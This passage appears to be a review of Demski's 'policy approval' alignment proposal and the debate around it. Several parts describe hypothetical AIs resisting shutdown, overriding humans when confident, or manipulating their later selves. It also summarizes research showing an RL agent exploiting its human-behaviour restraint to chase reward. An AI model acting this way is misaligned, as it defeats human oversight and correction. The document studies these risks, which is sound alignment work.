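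This case is also the main reason Demski thinks policy approval might help with corrigibility. If a value-learning AI is confident enough that its plan is good, it can treat human opposition as a mistake and resist it. A policy-approval AI could think its plan is good and still give way, because it thinks humans would want it to be corrigible on principle.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out an explanation from work on value learning of why an AI would accept being shut down. An AI that is unsure what people want should take their reaching for the off switch as evidence that it has got something wrong. MIRI replies that the AI could refuse to be shut down, keep learning until it has nothing more to find out about human preferences, and then do what it thinks best. If its method of learning was slightly wrong, it would end up confidently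 pursuing the wrong thing. Stuart Russell, whose group at Berkeley developed the approach, maintains that the AI would let people switch it off.

In Demski's case, the AI has no uncertainty about our values. Someone reaching for the off switch shows only that they expect the plan to fail, which the AI already knows. So even if Russell is right about AIs that are still learning what we want, his argument gives no protection here.

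Policy approval doesn't guarantee protection either. Demski acknowledged that the AI might conclude that humans wouldn't want it to be corrigible in a particular case. The AI also has to use its own beliefs to work out the human's beliefs and values, and it could get them wrong. He thought this was a lesser danger, because an AI that knew humans strongly disagreed with a plan would at least not carry it out. He suggested biasing the AI to require a lot of evidence before deciding that people didn't want it to defer to them. That seems sensible, but much of the protection would then come from the bias, which an engineer could also try adding to a value-learning AI.

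### Is the AI just bad at maximizing utility?

Shah wrote in his newsletter, "I disagree with the post but most likely I don't understand it". In the comments he worked out what he disagreed with. He had taken Demski to mean that an AI that perfectly maximized your true utility function would still not be aligned with you. But an AI that leaves with $10 when it could have had $500, or that betrays Earth to improbable aliens, isn't maximizing well. Shah suggested that the lesson was instead "Even assuming we know the true utility function, optimizing it is hard."

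Demski partly accepted this. He said his claim was about an AI that perfectly maximizes your utility *in expectation, according to some prior*. No agent can see the consequences of its actions beforehand, so every agent has to use expected utility as a stand-in for utility, and it can be a poor one if the prior is bad. This answers Shah's complaint well, but it makes the claim much less surprising, because everyone already knew that an agent with good values and bad beliefs can do harm.

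Demski and Shah disagree mainly about the case where the AI's beliefs are good. Demski imagined an AI that magically had the "true universe" prior and so was right about everything. He said humans would still have no reason to trust it, and might reasonably decide it was overconfident and want to shut it down. It would be aligned in his sense only if it could explain, in terms people could understand, why its prior must be right. Shah said that if we could somehow give an AI the true prior and the true utility function, he would consider the job done, whether or not it could explain itself. He didn't think such an AI would be corrigible, but he saw corrigibility as an easier target in practice rather than a requirement for alignment.

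Shah uses "aligned" to mean that things will actually go well, while Demski uses it to mean that people have good reason to expect them to. Shah agreed that Demski's sense was the better goal in practice, because nobody knows how to build the magical AI.

Demski also resisted Shah's version because rotation makes it doubtful whether there is a "true utility function" separate from a person's beliefs. Shah suggested that utilities and beliefs could be told apart because probabilities change with new information and idealized utilities don't. This doesn't work, since after a rotation the new probabilities also change with new information, and the new utility of each complete world also stays fixed. But the doubt about a true utility function affects Demski's cases as well, because they all assume that the AI knows it.

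### Would a value-learning AI adopt policy approval by itself?

If people want an AI to act on their beliefs, that is presumably one of their values. A value-learning AI would then learn this and behave like a policy-approval AI, or even rewrite itself as one. Demski didn't think this was true in general, though he wasn't sure. His counterexample was a simple agent with no such preference. For instance, a gardener who cares only about seedlings would still expect better results from an AI that used the gardener's beliefs, but the gardener's utility function would give a value-learning AI no reason to use them.

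Most people care about being listened to, but that may not be enough to stop the AI from overriding them. In the example of the plan, the AI expects to gain 4.5 units by going ahead. It will hold back if being overridden would itself harm the human by more than 4.5 units. If the AI becomes 99% sure that the plan will work, its expected gain rises to 8.9, and that harm would have to be almost twice as large to stop it. A value-learning AI weighs deference against other goods, and will override the human whenever it is confident that something else is worth more.

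A theorem in *Understanding Trust* makes it seem even less likely that the AI would rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT agent choosing a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as only its outward behaviour affects how well things go. Its policy could already include anything it could make its future self do. A value-learning AI of this kind would therefore see no advantage in switching to the human's prior. It might see one if people cared about *why* the AI deferred to them, not just whether it did, because the theorem's condition would then fail.

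### Whose expectations should count?

Both the theorem and Demski's cases depend on whose expectations one uses to judge the agent. Judged by the human's beliefs, policy approval by construction does at least as well as any other way of choosing an action, so whenever a value-learning AI chooses differently, the human will expect the result to be no better and usually worse. Demski counted this as an advantage. When a commenter predicted that counterexamples to policy approval would be easy to find, he agreed, but thought they would be harder to find than counterexamples to value learning. He pointed out that policy approval provably does what a human with coherent beliefs and values would want.

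But one can prove the same thing about value learning by using the AI's expectations. Suppose the AI is well calibrated, so that plans it rates at 95% work 95% of the time. Then the human loses an average of 4.5 units each time a policy-approval AI drops a plan like the one above. If the human's 40% is accurate instead, the human loses an average of 56 units each time a value-learning AI carries out such a plan. We can't tell from the example alone which of these situations we would be in.

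Still, one reason to give the human's expectations priority is that the human has to decide what to build. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another when it wouldn't choose to modify the other even if it could, and they ask whether people who built an AI to a given design would have reason to wish they had built it differently. Before the AI exists, people can answer that question only from their current beliefs. This explains why they would choose policy approval over an AI whose judgement they didn't trust, but it doesn't show that choosing it would make them better off.

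## Should a more capable AI act on human beliefs?

People want a capable AI largely because it will know things they don't, so making it act on their beliefs seems perverse. In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, a reader, jbash, objected that an AI that does what its owner already thinks best might as well follow orders. The point of a smarter AI, jbash argued, is to achieve things its owner couldn't foresee, in ways the owner couldn't think up. jbash wanted it to do whatever would leave its owner happiest with the world afterwards, but admitted that this gets "hairy" if the AI can change what the owner prefers.

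Shah made a similar objection with a lottery example. Suppose his AI has worked out the winning numbers, perhaps by running an enormous simulation of the world, and can't explain this to him. He would want it to buy the ticket, even though he wouldn't buy it himself.

Demski replied that this depends on what Shah thinks of the AI. A person's prior includes beliefs about whom to trust. If Shah thinks the AI is well calibrated about lottery tickets, he will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI concludes that the ticket will win, so a policy-approval AI will buy it.

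Say a ticket costs $1 and the prize is $1 million. If the human gives a number a 1% chance of winning when the AI concludes that it will, buying is worth

0.01 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $9,999.

If the human thinks the AI's conclusion isn't evidence about whether the ticket will win, their estimate of the chance of winning might stay at 1 in 10 million. By that estimate, buying the ticket loses 90 cents on average, so the AI doesn't buy it.

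The human needs only a little trust in the AI to want the ticket. A chance of 1 in a million is enough to break even, so the human only has to think the AI is ten times as likely to reach this conclusion about a winning number as about a losing one. The disputed plan, which could lose 100 units to gain 10, needed about a 91% chance of success. Policy approval gives a moderately trusted AI a lot of freedom when mistakes would do little harm and very little when they would be disastrous, which seems about right.

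Shah pointed out that an AI that really knows the winning lottery numbers will still sometimes not buy the ticket, which is a real loss. Demski answered that, from our perspective, it makes no sense to build an AI that acts in ways we have good reason to think are unreliable. The human can't tell an AI that knows the numbers from one that is equally confident but wrong.

### Trusting beliefs other than your own

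Demski's general answer to jbash was that if you trust some algorithm's beliefs P′ more than your own, you would want the AI to use P′, so it will. It can also use P′ if you would trust it only under certain conditions, as long as the AI can check them. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he writes this kind of trust as

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

Alice can think Bob's beliefs are better than hers because she doesn't yet know what they are. If she learns that Bob gives X a probability of y, she gives it the same probability.

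One reply to Demski was that you may like the idea of the AI telling you the right answer, but its actual action is to output a particular string of words, which you may think is very unlikely to be right. Perhaps the AI could treat "tell me the right answer" as a single basic action. But then it could presumably treat "do the right thing" as one too, which would bring back the unrestrained optimization that policy approval was supposed to prevent.

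Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the AI could do what he thought it could, but he didn't post one in the thread. The theorems he and his colleagues published in 2025 are about whether agents modify themselves.

The formula does suggest a partial answer, because the human judges an action *in a particular state e*, and e can include what a trusted program has just found. Suppose a manager needs one of a million possible schedules. The right one is worth 100 units and a wrong one costs 1. Recommending a schedule at random has an expected value of about −1. But if the manager thinks the planning program is right 95% of the time, recommending whichever schedule it has found is worth

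0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1 = 94.95.

So the AI should recommend that schedule, no matter how unlikely the manager would have thought it before the program ran. The same reasoning doesn't support "Do the right thing" unless the manager has a program they trust to find the right thing to do, and in that case they would want the AI to use it.

The program's output is a mathematical fact, so a perfectly rational manager would already know it. The schedule example therefore makes sense only if P_H can be uncertain about the results of calculations. This is a problem because nobody had a good updateless theory for that kind of uncertainty.

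People can also trust the wrong program. If the manager trusts a flawed planner and distrusts the AI's warnings about it, the AI will use the planner anyway. Demski admitted that this was a problem. He thought the AI could do "a little better" than simply accept such mistakes, but he wasn't sure it could solve the fundamental issue.

### Changing the human's mind

If the human doesn't believe in a good plan, the AI could explain it first. But Shah pointed out that a successful explanation changes the human's beliefs, so policy approval becomes "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate". An AI that rates plans by what the human will believe afterwards can gain as much from a misleading explanation as from an honest one.

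Demski's formula avoids this as written because it uses the human's prior, which nothing the AI says later can change. The AI will try to persuade someone only if that person would have thought beforehand that the attempt was a good idea.

The human prior in policy approval has to come from some particular time. In 2021, Demski compared an AI that always serves a person as they are at that moment with one that serves the person as they were when it was switched on. The first AI's aims keep changing, but only as much as the person's do. The second has more stable aims, but it might manipulate the person's later self, or stop them from shutting it down, because the earlier self would have wanted that. A fixed human prior makes policy approval more like the second design, even though the proposal was supposed to help with corrigibility.

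In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts there is a principled line between informing people and manipulating them. People's goals are partly undecided, and even a true fact can change those goals. We tend to think someone has manipulated us when our action comes from their free will instead of our own, but our own desires have causes too.

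Byrnes rejects the idea of an AI that gives us information without caring what we end up wanting. He argues that an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether we understand it, and that what we believe affects what we want. He also worries about relying on people's own judgement of which conversations are good for them, since an AI with other aims could gradually shift that judgement, and people who are good at influencing others usually call what they do counsel or inspiration.

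A commenter replied that one can describe some manipulation without mentioning free will. For example, one agent tells another something false, and the second predictably acts on it in a way that serves the first. This seems right, and a policy-approval AI would avoid such tricks if its human objected to them in advance. Byrnes says that people should judge an interaction beforehand, because someone who had been brainwashed would be happy about it afterwards. But judging beforehand doesn't help much if the person has no clear view about which kinds of persuasion they would accept.

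### Estimating the human's beliefs

A real AI doesn't have P_H and U_H, so it must use its own beliefs to estimate them. Research on a different kind of AI shows how a good estimate of human behaviour can fail. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies the common practice of training an AI to seek reward while penalizing it for straying too far from a model's predictions of what trusted people would do.

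The predictor can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the AI's reward. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the second hypothesis keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. More data doesn't change this ratio until the event happens, because both hypotheses have predicted the data equally well.

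Cohen and colleagues prove that an AI can exploit this. It can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then pursue reward almost perfectly, with a total penalty of about 20 bits in this example. With more training data, the remaining new events become more complex, but extremely slowly. When the researchers trained a language model in this way, it exploited the fact that its predictor is slow to rule out simple behaviour, and the result was bad but not catastrophic.

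This isn't a test of policy approval, because their AI has its own reward and uses the human model only as a restraint, while a policy-approval AI tries to do what the human would expect to be best. A one-in-a-million chance that the human would like a plan adds little to its expected value. The danger for policy approval is that the AI will overestimate how much the human would like a strange plan.

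Searching through many plans makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth nothing to the human, and the AI's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 3 units. An AI that knows how unreliable its estimates are can correct for this, but it will probably know least about their reliability when the plans are unfamiliar.

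A commenter on Demski's post had a related worry about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. The commenter thought that targeting policies would make this worse than targeting values, because a policy is a cruder target and leaves out whatever produces it. This objection applies better to imitation learning than to Demski's formula, which includes the beliefs and values that produce the human's preferences, though only as well as the AI can estimate them.

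Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the predictor with one that asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted person would do. They call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It would also suit policy approval, but they couldn't test the ideal version because it takes too much computation to run.

The human may also have no opinion for the AI to estimate. Demski noted that e could be a huge stream of data, parts of which no human could understand. Even 300 yes-or-no sensor readings have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, and nobody has a view on what the AI should do in each. He suggested having the AI choose between short descriptions of its policy, such as "shut the machine down if the trusted program predicts a fault". He didn't find this entirely satisfactory, because a short computer program can still be impossible to understand, and it isn't clear what would count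 as a correct description of one in human terms.

One commenter proposed a compromise they would choose if they had to pick an AI design immediately. The AI would maximize human utility according to its own beliefs, but ask for clarification when its choice differed too much from what policy approval recommends. In the lottery case, it would ask Shah before buying the ticket. This is an attractive way to handle most disagreements, but the AI would still have to estimate the human's beliefs and separate them from the human's values. It would also need another rule for cases where nobody can answer in time.

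### Which human beliefs?

Wei Dai thought the most important consideration was what probabilities are, and that Demski had left it out. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, Dai would want a smarter AI to work out the right ones. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want the AI to use his own probabilities. He was so unsure about this that he doubted he would want an AI to adopt any part of his current prior uncritically.

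Demski replied that Dai's prior already allows for changing his mind. An AI using it would act differently if it came across a good philosophical argument, and might spend a lot of effort looking for one. But Demski said he believed in policy approval only as far as he believed in UDT, "which is not entirely". He compared a person's prior to the state of a logical inductor, an algorithm that keeps improving its probabilities for mathematical statements. It isn't clear that the probabilities it has reached at some point are worth locking in forever.

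By 2020, Demski had a better answer to the complaint that human beliefs are bad. He agreed that people's actual beliefs are "radically broken and irrational", but thought the AI should use the prior they would endorse on reflection. The AI couldn't read this prior directly from their behaviour or their brains. He still thought learning it was as much a part of alignment as learning values.

The endorsed prior makes policy approval much more appealing but less definite. The 2018 formula specifies exactly what to do once you have P_H, but it provides no way to find out what someone would endorse, or to decide what to do if different ways of reflecting would lead them to endorse different things.

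John Wentworth's "pointers problem" arises because people care about things like trees and other people, which are variables in their own models of the world. An AI with a different model may not have variables for these things, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for the AI to pursue what people care about. Responding to Wentworth's account of the problem, Demski later said that he should have emphasized concepts like these instead of beliefs in his 2018 post. When he talked about beliefs, readers could easily imagine an AI that had the same concepts as they did and was just more accurate. He thought it was almost obvious that an AI should start with human concepts and improve them in ways that people endorse.

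His example in 2021 was depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. Suppose people can't understand it that way and want an AI to get rid of depression. The AI understands the separate problems but has no concept of depression. It shouldn't simply convince people that they are cured, but it would do a poor job if it used their crude model.

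Wentworth's approach translates between the human's model and the AI's. Demski thought this was close to right, but he worried that a good translation might not exist. He suggested looking at the problem from the human's side. If a psychiatrist had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, you might trust their judgment of how depressed someone was over your own. People can likewise believe that an AI's model tracks depression better than theirs does, even if they don't understand the AI's model. Demski proposed that the AI pursue human values using models that people believe track what they care about. It should aim to agree with the truth, as people understand it, because an AI that aimed to agree with their current opinions would have a reason to fool them.

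This gives jbash much of what they wanted, because the AI can use knowledge its owner lacks. For a perfectly rational person, it adds little to Demski's earlier point about trusting P′, but it is more useful for real people, who can recognize expertise in subjects where their own concepts are inadequate.

Wentworth and Demski disagreed about whether we need a general way to match concepts in different models. Demski thought we probably didn't, because how to match them depends on what each person would want. Wentworth thought there probably was a general method, as long as it could report an error when nothing matched. He expected few such errors if, as he believes, different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts. He agreed that the best solution would also need the philosophical work Demski had in mind.

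Some failures to match would be serious. Demski imagined people whose only reason to be moral, even to be honest or not murder relatives, was to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned there were no ghosts, they wouldn't trust their first reaction. An AI that used their current prior might treat that reaction as their considered view, when they would want help thinking it through.

### Learning which prior is right

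*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, which Demski first published in August 2024, defends his new decision theory "with applications to alignment". Its main application is to an AI that should update on which of two priors is the human one.

A commenter asked why an ordinary updateless AI wouldn't do this anyway, since its best policy is presumably to find out the answer and act on it. Demski replied with an example about values. An AI thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies, and it will learn which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Puppies are harder to make, so filling the world with them is worth 90 if people value puppies. The AI's best policy depends on whether each set of values also cares about what happens in the world where the other set is correct:

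| Policy | Each cares only about its own world | Each cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the second case, the AI makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies. Demski thinks the same thing can happen when an AI is learning which prior is correct. The commenter found such values hard to make sense of. Demski answered that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to rule out without learning.

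This changes the 2018 proposal considerably. The AI still shouldn't update on everything, but it can't keep its first estimate of the human prior fixed either. Demski also came to prefer the phrase "the correct prior" to "our prior", which is closer to Dai's view that the right prior is something to discover.

The forum writer Q Home, in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), calls policy approval "Anti-Copernican". Copernicus moved the human point of view out of the centre, and Demski puts it back by giving flawed human beliefs priority over an AI's cleverer ones. The comparison describes the disputed plan well but leaves out how much the AI may know and use. In Demski's later versions, human beliefs mostly decide which of the AI's beliefs to rely on.

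Q Home's own proposal gives human concepts a more modest role. People mainly care about things they can easily understand or affect, so an AI should be suspicious of plans that work through anything else. If asked to make cars pink, it may paint them, but it shouldn't arrange water droplets in the air to create the illusion of pink cars.

In their 2025 work on trust, Demski and colleagues want results that satisfy the "Vingean Principle", which holds that trust shouldn't require predicting what the other agent will do. jbash's complaint calls for such results, since nobody can predict every move of an AI smarter than they are. Their theorem about choosing a whole policy at once doesn't satisfy the principle, because a single calculation settles everything in advance. Their first theorem about choosing one action at a time does better, but it assumes that the agent's separate choices already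 fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They say that theorems of this kind need much more development before they can offer much practical advice about AI.
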